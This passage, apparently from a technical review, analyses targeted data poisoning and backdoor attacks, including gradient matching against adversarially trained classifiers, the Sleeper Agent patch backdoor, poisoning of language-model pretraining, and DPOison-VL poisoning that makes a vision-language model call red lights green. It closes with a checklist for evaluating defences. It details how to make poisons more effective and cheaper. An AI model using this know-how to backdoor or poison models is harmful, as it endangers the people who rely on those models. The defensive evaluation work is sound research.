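The exact objective need not take as much computation as its bilevel form implies. The attacker could search for $\delta^*$ with the defender's own ten-step method, hold it fixed for one update of the poison, and repeat the search after each update. In the two-weight model this loses nothing, because the shift depends only on the signs of the weights. With 2,000 poisons and 250 updates, the searches would need as many passes through the network as 100 epochs of ordinary training. The researchers' code page, *Poison adv training*, gives a command with eight restarts, which would raise this to 800 epochs. By the same count, training the defended surrogate for 40 epochs already takes about 440, so the searches with restarts would add substantial computation, but less than training two more surrogates.

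### Attack radius and defence radius

Zhang and colleagues claim that poisons can mislead the victim about the unmodified target only if the attack radius ε is larger than the defence radius ε0. The two-weight model shows the intuition. The attacker adds 0.5 to both coordinates of $(2,-1)$, and a defender facing positive weights subtracts ε0 from both. What remains is a change of $r=\varepsilon-\varepsilon_0$ in each coordinate, and the alignment with the target's gradient becomes

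$$\frac{(2+r)+2(-1+r)}{\sqrt5\,\sqrt{(2+r)^2+(-1+r)^2}}=\frac{3r}{\sqrt5\,\sqrt{5+2r+2r^2}}.$$

This is positive exactly when ε is larger than ε0. The second column of the table rescales the defence radius to an attacker with a pixel radius of 16:

| Defence radius in the example | Equivalent when ε = 16 | Poison after the defender's shift | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (2.5, −0.5) | 0.26 |
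| 0.0625 | 2 | (2.4375, −0.5625) | 0.23 |
| 0.25 | 8 | (2.25, −0.75) | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 16 | (2, −1) | 0 |
| 0.75 | 24 | (1.75, −1.25) | −0.16 |

The table shows only how the shift affects the gradient, not whether the attack succeeds, because with positive weights the toy model already labels the target +1. It suggests why an objective that ignores the shift can work against a small defence radius. The shift reduces alignment by about a tenth at the equivalent of radius 2 and by almost half at the equivalent of radius 8. An attacker who computed gradients on the unshifted poisons would not detect this reduction.

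The claim is weaker as a general rule. A defender with a radius of at least ε could undo the attacker's change completely, but the defender doesn't know what that change was and moves the image in the direction that raises the loss. With weights of $(1,-1)$, this direction helps the attacker. A defence radius of 0.5 turns even the unpoisoned example $(2,-1)$ into $(1.5,-0.5)$, which has an alignment of 0.14 with the target's gradient.

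As with robust error-minimising noise, ε0 ≥ ε guarantees that the worst-case loss on each poison is at least as high as the loss on its clean version. A victim that drives this worst-case loss close to zero must therefore classify the clean labrador photographs correctly. This does not determine how it will classify the otter, which is not in the training set. The guarantee that Tao and colleagues prove for a defence radius of 2ε doesn't determine this either, because it concerns the average loss over test images, which one misclassified target hardly changes.

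Research on poisons that lower overall accuracy gives another reason for caution, because it shows that an attack can't be ruled out just by comparing its radius with the defence radius. Many researchers in this area also believed that poisons could hardly harm an adversarially trained model whose defence radius was at least the attack radius. Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2023) challenge this belief in *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?* with an attack that, according to *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025), makes images from different classes share features. One version pushes each image away from the centre of its own class in the network's feature space, and another pulls it towards the centre of the nearest other class. The attack affects accuracy on the whole test set rather than aiming at one target, so it doesn't refute the claim by Zhang and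 colleagues.

Their own targeted experiments can't settle the matter, because the attack radius, which ranged from 4 to 16, was always at least twice the defence radius of 2.

Geiping and colleagues offer some independent support in an appendix to their 2021 study. They remark that an attacker can overcome evasion adversarial training with a small radius by sampling adversarial noise and adding it to the poisons while optimising them, which is close to the exact objective above. They found that this helps only when the defence radius is smaller than the attack radius, but they give no success rates. The same idea failed against poison adversarial training, perhaps because the defender's perturbation there also depends on the random choice of stand-in targets. In evasion adversarial training, the perturbation depends mainly on the poison and the current weights, so the attacker can anticipate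 it more easily when optimising the poisons.

Even if a larger defence radius blocks these attacks, it lowers ordinary accuracy. On clean CIFAR-10 data, Zhang and colleagues measured ordinary accuracy of 81.5% for a defence radius of 8, 72.3% for 12 and 62.0% for 16. In Geiping and colleagues' last-layer test against Bullseye Polytope, raising the radius from 8 to 16 cut accuracy from 77.80% to 58.98% without further lowering poison success.

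### The test on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet

For each dataset, Zhang and colleagues randomly drew ten combinations of target and adversarial label, and made one set of poisons for each combination. The surrogate was a ResNet-18 trained with the defence for 40 epochs. They then trained five new victims on the poisoned data, four ResNet-18s and one VGG-11, each for 40 epochs with a defence radius of 2. The baseline was ordinary gradient matching with an ordinary ResNet-18 surrogate.

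The attacker could change pixels by up to 16 and alter 4% of CIFAR-10 or 0.5% of Tiny ImageNet. Besides the usual poison success on the unmodified target, Zhang and colleagues measured success on a shifted target, which they perturbed by up to 2 so as to raise the victim's loss on its correct label:

| Dataset | Victim | Ordinary matching, unmodified target | Ordinary matching, shifted target | Adapted attack, unmodified target | Adapted attack, shifted target |
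|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 0% | 2.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-11 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Tiny ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 32.5% | 35% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | VGG-11 | 0% | 50% | 0% | 80% |

On CIFAR-10, the 62.5% success rate is 25 successes among 40 ResNets. Each group of four victims shared a target and a set of poisons, so the 40 trials are not independent. The standard error is between 8 and 15 percentage points, depending on how often victims in the same group gave the same result. The difference from zero successes in 40 is still far too large to be due to chance.

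Targets also differ greatly in difficulty. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* compares ordinary gradient matching on CIFAR-10 across ten targets that its difficulty measure ranks as easy and ten it ranks as hard. At a 1% budget, the attack succeeded every time on the easy targets and 63.8% of the time on the hard ones. A 5% budget raised success on the hard targets only to 72.5%. A different draw of ten targets could therefore have moved the 62.5% noticeably in either direction.

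The VGG-11 results are few, but they matter because the attacker in Zhang and colleagues' threat model does not know the victim's architecture. The attack never worked on an unmodified target when the victim's architecture differed from the surrogate's. Its success on shifted targets in Tiny ImageNet suggests that the poisons had moved the victim's decision boundary close to the target, so that a small shift at test time was enough. But targeted poisoning doesn't allow that shift. Zhang and colleagues also report no clean VGG-11 for comparison, so it is unclear how often the shift alone would have produced the adversarial label. A mixed ensemble of surrogates had helped against undefended VGG-11 victims, but they report no such ensemble of defended surrogates.

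They conclude from the higher success on Tiny ImageNet that models with more classes are more vulnerable, and note that they poisoned a smaller share of that dataset. Comparing shares of the dataset is misleading because 0.5% of Tiny ImageNet is enough to poison all 500 training images in one class, while 4% of CIFAR-10 is 2,000 of a class's 5,000 images. The higher success may come from the number of classes, the larger poisoned share of one class, or other differences between the datasets.

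It is also unclear which class the poisons came from. In *Witches' Brew*, they already have the adversarial label. Zhang and colleagues say they drew them from a "base class", which in their list of settings differs from the adversarial class in every trial (dog and frog, for example). The base class column may actually show the target's class. Anyone repeating the test should check this in the code, because poisons with a different label would make the attack considerably harder.

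### Smaller radii, smaller budgets and other victims

To compare attack radii, Zhang and colleagues measured the gap between each victim's scores for the correct and adversarial labels, then took the median over all victims. The paper's formula has the opposite sign from its plots, but the code page confirms that values below zero mean most attacks succeeded. The attack needed a radius of 16 on CIFAR-10, but a radius of 8 was enough on Tiny ImageNet.

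With a radius of 16 on CIFAR-10, the median attack also needed a budget of at least 4% of the data to succeed. Ordinary gradient matching hardly worked even at 8%. These budgets are well above the 1% that Geiping and colleagues used in most of their tests of poison adversarial training, so comparing the 62.5% here with their 0% does not show which defence is stronger.

The poisons also worked against two variants of the defence, although the attacker had prepared for the standard one. Friendly adversarial training limits how far each perturbation goes beyond the point where the model makes a mistake, and fast adversarial training computes each perturbation in a single step. In 30 runs each, poison success was 56.7% for both on the unmodified target, but only 40.0% and 36.7%, respectively, on shifted targets. The shift is meant to make the model fail, but it only moves the target away from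 its correct label, so it may have pushed some targets past the adversarial class into a third one.

Poisons made for the defended model succeeded 40% of the time against ordinary training, compared with 95% for ordinary gradient matching at the same radius and budget. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to the features each kind of model uses. Adversarially trained networks rely more on patterns that a person would also recognise, and the poisons made for them contain visible traces of such patterns. Poisons made on an ordinary surrogate look more like random noise. An attacker who doesn't know whether the victim uses the defence therefore has to choose which kind of model to target. Zhang and colleagues suggest dividing the poisoned data between several strategies, but this leaves fewer poisons for each, and they did not test how well it works.

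### What caused the improvement

Zhang and colleagues credit the higher success rate to the defended surrogate. Their comparison can't establish this on its own, because the two attacks differed in at least four ways:

| | Ordinary gradient matching | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | Ordinary training | Evasion adversarial training, radius 2 |
| Reward for high loss | No | Yes |
| Augmentation while making poisons | Yes | No |
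| Update of the poisons | Adam, step size 0.1 | Projected gradient descent, step size 0.01 |

The results against ordinary training make the surrogate the most likely explanation. If the loss term or the optimiser had made the attack stronger in general, the adapted attack would probably have done better against both kinds of victim. But each attack did better against the kind of victim that matched its surrogate. The loss term might still have helped against the defended victims specifically. The comparison that would show this is missing, and needs only one more set of runs, with the defended surrogate and λ set to zero. Another set, using the exact objective, would show how the simplification affects the attack.

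A stronger attack probably exists, because this one did not account for the victims' data augmentation, which randomly shifted, cropped and flipped every image. The same omission greatly weakened gradient matching against undefended victims. The effect may differ for defended networks, but an evaluator who adapts this attack should add the augmentation before taking 62.5% as the best an attacker can do.

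The largest gap in the evidence is that Zhang and colleagues tested their targeted attack only against a defence radius of 2, whereas they tested their sticker and the robust error-minimising noise against radii from 4 to 16. The results show that evasion adversarial training with a very small radius is not a reliable defence against targeted poisoning, but it remains untested how well the attack would work against a radius of 8, where the defender's shift is four times as large and the surrogate's features would differ more from those of an ordinary network.

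### Longer training makes the poisons more effective

The victims in these tests trained for 40 epochs, which Zhang and colleagues chose to limit computation and avoid robust overfitting. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found on four datasets, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, that additional adversarial training greatly reduces accuracy on perturbed test images. In standard training, additional epochs rarely harm accuracy on new data, so people usually train deep networks for as long as they can. Stopping early was the best remedy Rice and colleagues tried, and it matched the gains from virtually all recent improvements to adversarial training.

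To see how training length affects poisoning, Zhang and colleagues took one set of CIFAR-10 poisons, made with a radius of 16 and a budget of only 1%. They trained eight victims on it for each of three lengths:

| Training length | Success, unmodified target | Success, shifted target |
|---|---|---|
| 40 epochs | 0% | 0% |
| 60 epochs | 62.5% | 100% |
| 80 epochs | 100% | 100% |

Accuracy on perturbed test images peaked and then declined in the two longer runs, but not in the 40-epoch run. A plausible explanation is that an overfitted model fits individual training images, including the poisons, more closely. The surrogate trained for only 40 epochs, so the attacker did not need to copy the longer schedule.

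All 24 runs used the same target, so they show that training length can determine whether an attack works, but not how often it does. The longer runs also gave the victim more updates on the poisons, so the result doesn't isolate overfitting as the cause. Zhang and colleagues did not check whether a defender who stops training at peak robust accuracy is safe. Testing the target at regular intervals during one long run would show this, as well as whether the attack starts to succeed when robust accuracy begins to fall. They also did not try ordinary gradient matching on the longer runs, so the overfitted victims may have been vulnerable even to an attacker who ignored the defence.

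A defender could easily make this mistake without noticing any sign of poisoning, because robust overfitting also occurs on clean data. In a separate 40-epoch comparison with a 4% budget, the accuracy curves of clean and poisoned victims were almost indistinguishable. An evaluator should therefore train victims for as long as the defender would and use the defender's own stopping rule.

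## Retraining while the poisons are being made, and what retraining costs

When Geiping and colleagues attacked poison adversarial training, they trained the defended surrogate once, on clean data, and then used it to make all their poisons. Its weights therefore reflected the defence but not the poisons. A victim trains on the poisons from the start, which moves its weights away from those the attacker used to compute the gradients. An attacker can correct for this by retraining the surrogate on the partly finished poisons, optimising them further at the new weights, and repeating the cycle.

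In the notation of the bilevel problem, a surrogate trained on clean data has weights $\theta(0)$, while the victim, trained on the poisoned data, has weights $\theta(\Delta)$. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes bilevel attacks as a loop in which the attacker trains a model on the current poisons until it reaches a local minimum, uses that model to update the poisons, and starts again. Retraining after each of 250 updates would take 250 training runs per target, whereas *Sleeper Agent* retrains four times.

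### How poisons weaken their own alignment

The two-weight model shows the problem once the attacker has two poisons, because the direction of their summed gradient depends on how large the model's error is on each, and training changes those errors.

Suppose the target is again $(1,2)$ and the surrogate has weights $(0,-0.5)$, which give the target its correct label, −1. The attacker controls two poisons, $(3,0)$ and $(1,-1)$, both with label +1. A victim that starts from the surrogate's weights takes one step of size 1 on their average gradient:

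| | Before the step | After the step |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | (0, −0.5) | (0.94, −0.69) |
| Error on (3, 0) | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| Error on (1, −1) | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| Alignment of the summed gradient with the target's | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| Output for the target | −1 | −0.44 |

The first poison helps the attack, but the model learns it almost immediately, so its gradient shrinks. The second poison pushes the target's output the wrong way and now cancels almost all of the first poison's remaining effect. Another step raises the target's output by only 0.003.

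Retraining the surrogate on these poisons would show this. If the attacker may change each coordinate by 0.5, moving the second poison to $(1.5,-0.5)$ raises the alignment at the new weights from 0.01 to 0.27. At the original weights, the same change raises it only from 0.26 to 0.35, so an attacker who never retrains would underestimate how much the change helps.

### What Sleeper Agent adds to gradient matching

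The backdoor in *Sleeper Agent* should make the victim give the adversarial label to any image from one source class, such as dogs, once a small colourful patch covers part of it. The adversarial loss is therefore an average over many images:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_k+p,\theta),\,y^{\text{adv}}\big),$$

where $x_1,\dots,x_K$ are training images from the source class and $p$ is the patch. The attacker then matches gradients as before, perturbing images from the adversarial class. These poisons never contain the patch, so someone who inspects the training data won't find it there. On CIFAR-10 the patch is 8 by 8 pixels, about 6% of the image, and success means the share of patched test images that receive the adversarial label.

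The attacker also chooses which images to poison, taking the candidates with the largest gradients at the surrogate's weights. The matching objective does not depend on gradient size, so images that start with larger gradients should have more influence on training once the attacker has aligned those gradients in the desired direction. These will tend to be images that the surrogate classifies with little confidence.

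For CIFAR-10, the attacker makes 250 updates to the poisons, stopping after every 50 to retrain the surrogate for 40 epochs on the data as it then stands. That gives four retrainings, with 50 more updates after the last one. For ImageNet there are two. (The published pseudocode would trigger a third, with one update left, because it rounds the interval down to 83. Anyone copying it should remove that retraining, which costs a full training run and achieves almost nothing.)

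With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned at a radius of 16 and ResNet-18s as both surrogate and victim, the attack's designers measured the contribution of each component:

| Attack | Success (standard error) |
|---|---|
| Patch always in the same corner | 19.25% (3.01) |
| Patch in random positions | 33.95% (4.57) |
| Random positions and retraining | 59.42% (5.78) |
| Random positions and image selection | 63.49% (6.13) |
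| Random positions, retraining and image selection | 85.27% (5.90) |

Retraining raised the success rate by 25 percentage points without image selection and by 22 with it. On ImageNet, with 0.05% of the images poisoned, two retrainings raised it from 22% to 44%. Each difference is at least 2.5 times its approximate standard error, so retraining almost certainly helps. On CIFAR-10, the success rate was 70.66% with two retrainings, 85.27% with four and 86.48% with eight, so four gave nearly all of the benefit.

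It is less certain why retraining helps. Each retraining gives the attacker a new set of weights as well as a model that has adapted to the poisons, and using several sets of weights improves gradient matching even without that adaptation. Four surrogates trained only on clean data reached 74.81%, compared with 85.27% for one surrogate retrained four times, which takes five training runs instead of four. This suggests that the adaptation itself helps, but the standard errors are 4.10 and 5.90 percentage points, so the gap could be due to chance. The comparison also lacks a control in which the attacker retrains just as often on clean data.

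### Tests against defences

The designers of *Sleeper Agent* also tested it against victims that used several training-time defences:

| Victim's training | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 85.27% | 92.31% |
| Mixup | 69.75% | 91.32% |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning, 5 epochs of unlearning | 70.72% | 87.53% |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning, 20 epochs of unlearning | 59.51% | 64.55% |
| Evasion adversarial training, defence radius 4 | 52.83% | 88.63% |
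| Differentially private training | 13.14% | 70.00% |

Anti-Backdoor Learning tries to identify poisoned examples during training and then makes the model unlearn them. Defences that act before or after training reduced both the attack's success rate and the model's accuracy. Filtering the data by activation clustering cut the success rate to 15.17%, but accuracy fell to 72.38%. Pruning suspicious neurons from the finished model brought the success rate below 20% only when accuracy was about 50% or lower.

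*Sleeper Agent* describes no surrogate trained with any of these defences, so the table gives the success rates of an attacker who did not adapt to them. Most of the defences fail even against this attacker, since the attack succeeds on more than half of the patched images. The 13.14% success rate against differentially private training might rise if the attack were adapted, because imitating the noise made gradient matching much more successful against such training in tests by Borgnia and colleagues.

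The 52.83% result against evasion adversarial training is surprising, because Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary gradient matching never succeeded against a defence radius of only 2, even with four times the poison budget. But a visible patch at test time gives the attacker much more control than an unmodified target does. The victims also trained for 80 epochs instead of 40, a change that made one of Zhang and colleagues' sets of poisons far more effective. Image selection and retraining may also have helped.

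Neither *Sleeper Agent* nor the 2021 study by Geiping and colleagues combines repeated retraining with a defended surrogate. To combine them, an attacker would train the surrogate on clean data with the victim's defence, update the poisons 50 times, retrain the surrogate on the poisoned data with the same defence, and repeat the last two steps. The benefit is hard to predict. A defence that works well should keep the poisons from moving the weights very far in the direction the attacker wants, which would leave retraining less to correct. But the poisons also have to remain effective through a whole training run with the defence, and an attacker who never retrains can't measure whether they do.

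### The compute calculation

Such a combination is expensive because defended training is slow. Geiping and colleagues report their timings for one RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer graphics card. Training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with poison adversarial training takes about 4 hours 10 minutes, and making the poisons takes about 5 minutes. Each trial needs a defended surrogate and a defended victim:

$$4\,\text{h}\,10 + 5\,\text{min} + 4\,\text{h}\,10 = 8\,\text{h}\,25.$$

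They round the time for each trial to about 8 hours, which gives 160 hours for 20 trials, but adding up the parts gives 168 hours. The attack takes only 1% of the time, so shortening it would save an evaluator very little.

The surrogate trains on clean data and doesn't depend on the target, so all 20 trials can share one. Retraining can't be shared in this way because each target has its own poisons. Four retrainings take 16 hours 40 minutes per target, or 333 hours for 20 targets:

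| Plan for 20 targets | Surrogate training | Making poisons | Victim training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new defended surrogate for each target | 83 h 20 | 1 h 40 | 83 h 20 | 168 h 20 |
| One shared defended surrogate | 4 h 10 | 1 h 40 | 83 h 20 | 89 h 10 |
| One shared surrogate, then four retrainings per target | 337 h 30 | 1 h 40 | 83 h 20 | 422 h 30 |

Sharing one surrogate nearly halves the total time, but the trials then don't capture the variation between surrogates. If that surrogate is a poor match for the victims, the attack will be weaker in all 20 trials, and a standard error that assumes the trials are independent will be too small. A reasonable compromise is to train four surrogates and use each for five targets. This takes 101 hours 40 minutes, only 12.5 hours more than using one.

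The last plan takes about two and a half weeks on one card, or a little over two days on eight. Cutting the retrainings from four to two would save 167 hours, but on CIFAR-10 two retrainings gave *Sleeper Agent* only about a third of the improvement that four did. An undefended run in Geiping and colleagues' experiments took just under 16 minutes, so the same 80 retrainings would take about 21 hours against a victim without the defence.

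The test is also much quicker if the victim starts from a pre-trained network. Geiping and colleagues estimate that each trial takes two runs of about an hour if the victim fine-tunes the network, or two of about 35 minutes if it retrains only the last layer. At those rates, 20 trials take about 40 hours with fine-tuning and about 23 hours with last-layer retraining, but the attacker's problem is easier in both cases.

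### Cheaper substitutes

An evaluator can save compute on the surrogate but should train the victims in full, with the real defence. A crude surrogate can only make the attack look weaker than it is, so if poisons made on one still work against a properly defended victim, the defence has failed.

The easiest way to reduce training is to download a surrogate. For ImageNet, *Sleeper Agent* starts from pre-trained networks in the public torchvision library, so the attacker only has to do the later retraining. But an ordinary public network has learned the wrong features for attacking a defended victim. Public adversarially trained networks are a closer match, though their defence radius and training schedule may differ from the victim's. A mismatch in radius isn't always harmful, since Tao and colleagues found that a surrogate with a smaller radius than the victim's worked best for their attack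 on robustness. Public networks trained against simulated poisons are likely to be much harder to find.

Training for fewer epochs also saves time. The surrogates in *Sleeper Agent* trained for 40 epochs and the victims for 80, and the attack still reached a success rate of 85%. A much shorter schedule is riskier because developers usually lower the learning rate in stages, and a surrogate that stops before the last reductions may have weights and confidence levels that the finished victim never has. If retraining with poison adversarial training took 10 epochs instead of 40, four retrainings for each of 20 targets would take about 83 hours instead of 333. Whether the shorter retrainings would keep most of the benefit needs testing, ideally on an undefended victim first, where the full version takes little time to run.

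An attacker can also approximate the defence by using one optimisation step in evasion adversarial training instead of ten, which would cut the work per batch from about eleven passes through the network to two. The surrogate might then still rely on fragile features that the victim has been trained not to use. Zhang and colleagues found that poisons made for the ten-step defence also worked against the one-step version, but this shortcut works only if poisons made for the one-step version also work against the ten-step defence.

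Attacks lose more success with smaller or simpler networks. In *Sleeper Agent*, the success rate against a ResNet-18 victim was 57.47% with a VGG11 surrogate, compared with 85.27% with a ResNet-18 surrogate. With a ResNet-18 surrogate and a VGG11 victim, it was 31.96%. The victim had no defence in either test with mismatched architectures. A mismatch might reduce success more when the victim has a defence, since the adapted attack by Zhang and colleagues never worked on an unmodified target across architectures.

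### Gradient matching in language-model training

Training a language model takes far more computation, which makes retraining less practical. *Winter Soldier* applies gradient matching to pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, so that a dataset's owner can detect unauthorised use. The owner picks a secret prompt of 256 random tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) and a short random response, then writes poisons whose gradient aligns with the gradient for training a model to give that response. The secret never appears in the training data.

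The researchers trained victim models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters from scratch. They made the poisons on one cleanly trained surrogate and did not retrain the surrogate on the poisons. The strongest result came from the 1.4-billion-parameter model, with four secrets of five response tokens each and less than 0.005% of the training tokens poisoned. A model that had never seen the data would do as well by chance with probability $1.09\times10^{-55}$.

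The test behind that number counts how many secret tokens appear among the model's most likely predictions at each position, using lists of up to 20 predictions. With a vocabulary of about 49,000 tokens, the published value is consistent with 17 of the 20 secret tokens appearing among the model's top 19 predictions. This is excellent evidence that the model trained on the data, but it is a weaker result than making the model produce the response. The larger model's stronger result may not come from size alone, because it trained on 10 billion tokens and the two smaller models trained on 5 billion.

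Larger surrogates produced more effective poisons even when the victim was small. Against the 135-million-parameter victim, with one-token responses, the chance probability was about $8\times10^{-4}$ with a surrogate of the same size, $2\times10^{-7}$ with the 360-million-parameter surrogate and $3\times10^{-11}$ with the largest. The smallest surrogate did worst even though it had trained on 100 billion tokens and the others on 20 billion. An evaluator who uses a small surrogate to save computation could therefore underestimate the attack, even if the surrogate matches the victim exactly.

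No training-time defence was in place. But a standard text-quality classifier rated every poison as low quality, so a developer who filters the training data could remove them before training.

Jian and Yang (2026), in *DPOison-VL*, apply gradient matching to a later stage, preference training. The developer gives a vision-language model pairs of answers to a question about an image and trains it to favour the better one. The attacker contributes pairs in which the preferred answer really is better, and changes only the image, by at most 8 per pixel. The attacker wants the trained model to give a wrong answer about a whole class of unmodified images, such as calling red traffic lights green.

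They tested four models with about 1 to 8 billion parameters. On Qwen3-VL-2B, which has about 2 billion parameters, poisons amounting to 2% of the clean preference data made the model call red lights green in 98.0% of test images and identify Donald Trump as Joe Biden in 79.8%. With 5% poisons, it called red cars blue in 66.5% of test images. Random perturbations of the same size succeeded at most 2.5% of the time, and feature collision at most 12.5%. The attacker also ranks the finished poisons by how much each should shift the model's preference and keeps the best. Choosing them at random instead lowered the success rate by about six or seven percentage points.

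The attacker doesn't need to train a surrogate, let alone retrain one, because the victim starts from public weights that the attacker can download. Preference training is also short. With about 12,500 pairs, batches of 64 and two epochs, the victim makes roughly 390 updates, compared with about 15,600 for a CIFAR-10 victim trained from random weights for 40 epochs.

Jian and Yang give a bound that shows why this matters. Let $A_0$ be the inner product of the target's gradient and the full training gradient at the starting weights. The training gradient never exceeds length $G$, and the inner product changes by at most $L_A$ times the distance the weights move. After $h$ steps of gradient descent with step size $\eta$, the inner product is at least

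$$A_0-\eta h\,L_A G.$$

The alignment is therefore certain to stay positive only while $\eta h$ is below $A_0/(L_A G)$. Beyond that point the poisons may still work, but the initial alignment no longer guarantees it. Retraining a surrogate replaces this worst-case estimate with a measurement at later weights. The bound covers plain gradient descent, but the victims were trained with AdamW, which rescales each weight's update.

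These success rates were also measured on victim models that had no training-time defence. Jian and Yang evaluate two possible defences, image preprocessing and filtering in feature space, but both act on the data instead of the training procedure. An adaptive attack on defended preference training could start from the same public weights and retrain a surrogate for a few hundred updates at a time. Retraining takes much more compute when the target is pre-training. One 1.4-billion-parameter model in *Winter Soldier* took 128 GPU-hours on A100s, so four retrainings would take 512 GPU-hours for each set of poisons, before adding the compute for any defence.

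## Judging an attack that fails

A few checks can usually show whether an attack failed because the defence is sound or because the attack predicted the defended training badly. Their order matters because it is only worth investigating why poisons fail on a defended victim once they are known to work on an undefended one.

### Undefended victims first

The evaluator first runs the same attack code, with an ordinary surrogate, against victim models trained without the defence. If the attack fails there too, it probably has a bug, too few updates or poisons from the wrong class, and its failure against the defence is not evidence that the defence works.

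A published success rate can't replace this run. In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, gradient matching fooled 45% of undefended ResNet-18s on 100 public benchmark datasets made at a radius of 8. *SAGE* used new poisons under nominally the same conditions and reported 75% in 20 trials, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance.

A low undefended success rate also makes it harder to tell whether a defence works. In *SAGE*, feature collision at a radius of 8 succeeded in 3 of 20 undefended trials and in none after the defence had cleaned the data. If the defence had no effect, all three successes would fall in the undefended trials about 12% of the time. Bullseye Polytope went from 20 successes in 20 trials to none, which would almost never happen by chance. When the undefended rate is low, evaluators can learn more by also reporting results for only the targets where the undefended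 attack worked.

Running the defended test once with no pixel limit is also useful, because the attacker can then turn every poison into a copy of the target with the adversarial label. Most training procedures would learn that label from 500 copies. If the victim doesn't, either the code has a fault or the defence discards or overrides such images, and the evaluator should find out which.

### Gradient masking and poor transfer

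The next thing to measure is the alignment that the attack reaches on the defended surrogate, computed on the inputs the victim will actually train on. If 250 updates barely raise it, the cause may be gradient masking. There is a simple numerical test for this. Moving every pixel a small distance $h$ against the sign of its gradient should lower the matching loss $\mathcal{B}$ by a predictable amount:

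$$\mathcal{B}\big(\Delta-h\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\Delta\mathcal{B})\big)\;\approx\;\mathcal{B}(\Delta)-h\,\|\nabla_\Delta\mathcal{B}\|_1.$$

If the loss falls by much less than this, or rises, the gradient is misleading the optimiser. Some discrepancy is normal, because in networks built from ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs) the weight gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off. Running the same test on an ordinary surrogate shows how much to expect. If the defence is random, both evaluations need to use the same random draw.

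*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists other symptoms of gradient masking in test-time attacks, and they carry over well to poisoning. Random perturbations beat optimised ones, one step beats many, a larger perturbation limit doesn't help, or attacks without access to the model's gradients beat attacks that use them. The closest equivalent of the last symptom in poisoning is that poisons made on an ordinary surrogate beat those made on a defended one. Geiping and colleagues blamed gradient masking when running their defence inside the attack weakened the attack, and checking for these symptoms could have confirmed or refuted that explanation.

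If the gradients pass the test and alignment stays low after more updates and restarts, there may be no well-aligned poisons within the radius for the defended network. This result is about the best evidence for a defence that a failed attack can provide.

If the poisons transfer poorly, the attack appears to succeed on the surrogate but has no effect on the victim. The evaluator can detect this by measuring gradient alignment on another defended network that was trained from different random weights and wasn't used to make the poisons. The evaluator can then save the victim's weights every few epochs to check whether the alignment lasts and whether the adversarial loss on the target falls.

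| Alignment on the surrogate | Alignment on a fresh defended network | Adversarial loss in the victim | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, and gradients fail the numerical test | Low | Unchanged | Gradient masking |
| Low, but gradients pass | Low | Unchanged | Too little optimisation, or no suitable poisons within the radius |
| High | Low | Unchanged | Poor transfer |
| High | High | Falls, but the label stays correct | Too few poisons to outweigh the clean data |
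| High | High | Unchanged | The victim follows a different gradient from the one the attacker matched |

Gradient masking and poor transfer also have different remedies. Averaging over random draws, or replacing a step of the defence with a smoother one, can help against masking. An attack that transfers poorly needs more surrogates, augmentation or retraining on the poisons.

A victim may follow a different gradient because the poisons have been removed from its training data. Removed poisons contribute nothing to training, however well aligned their gradients are. EPIC, the defence proposed in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, tries to remove them after a warm-up period. It repeatedly picks representative examples from each class, assigns every other example to the representative with the most similar gradient, and drops any representative that has no others assigned to it.

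### Giving the attacker more

Any change permitted at a radius of 8 is also permitted at 16, so a competent attack should do at least as well with the larger radius. In *SAGE*, gradient matching against undefended victims succeeded 75%, 95% and 100% of the time at radii of 8, 16 and 22. If the success rate stays at, say, 30% or falls as the radius grows, the optimiser is probably limiting it. If the rate stays at zero, the attack may just be far from working, so the evaluator should also record the gap between the victim's scores for the correct and adversarial labels.

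Results in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* show how misleading a single radius can be. They cover EPIC and poison adversarial training, where $s$ is again the share of each batch that the defender poisons. The percentage after EPIC is the share of the data that it picks as representatives. All victims trained for 40 epochs:

| Defence | Success at radius 8 (100 datasets) | Success at radius 16 (20 datasets) |
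|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 90% |
| Poison adversarial training, $s=0.25$ | 4% | 35% |
| Poison adversarial training, $s=0.5$ | 1% | 10% |
| Poison adversarial training, $s=0.75$ | 0% | 0% |
| EPIC, 10% | 2.7% | 10% |
| EPIC, 20% | 1.3% | 0% |

At a radius of 8, poison adversarial training looks strong even with $s=0.25$, but at a radius of 16 more than a third of the attacks succeed. These attacks used standard poisons that were not adapted to either defence, so an adapted attack might succeed more often.

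The evaluator should vary the poison budget in the same way, and plot the lowest $\mathcal{B}$ found against the number of restarts. If the curve is still falling at the last restart, the attack hasn't converged. Training length also affects the result. On the same 100 datasets, the attack succeeded against undefended victims 25% of the time after 40 epochs and 45% after 200. Longer training had an even larger effect in the test of evasion adversarial training by Zhang, Song and colleagues.

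### Other attack objectives

A defence can stop one attack objective but not another. Confusion Training looks for poisons by training on the suspect data together with deliberately mislabelled clean images. In last-layer tests at a radius of 16, *SAGE* reports attack success rates against this defence of 5% for feature collision and 70% for Bullseye Polytope, so anyone who tested only feature collision would have overestimated the defence.

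An evaluator can reasonably count a target as vulnerable if any permitted attack works on it, but each extra attack is another chance for a victim to make the desired mistake by accident. The evaluator should therefore repeat apparent successes on a new victim and check how often defended models trained on clean data give the target the adversarial label.

### What zero successes can rule out

Suppose the attack passes these checks and still never succeeds in 20 trials. If its true success rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no successes is $(1-p)^{20}$. This drops to 5% at

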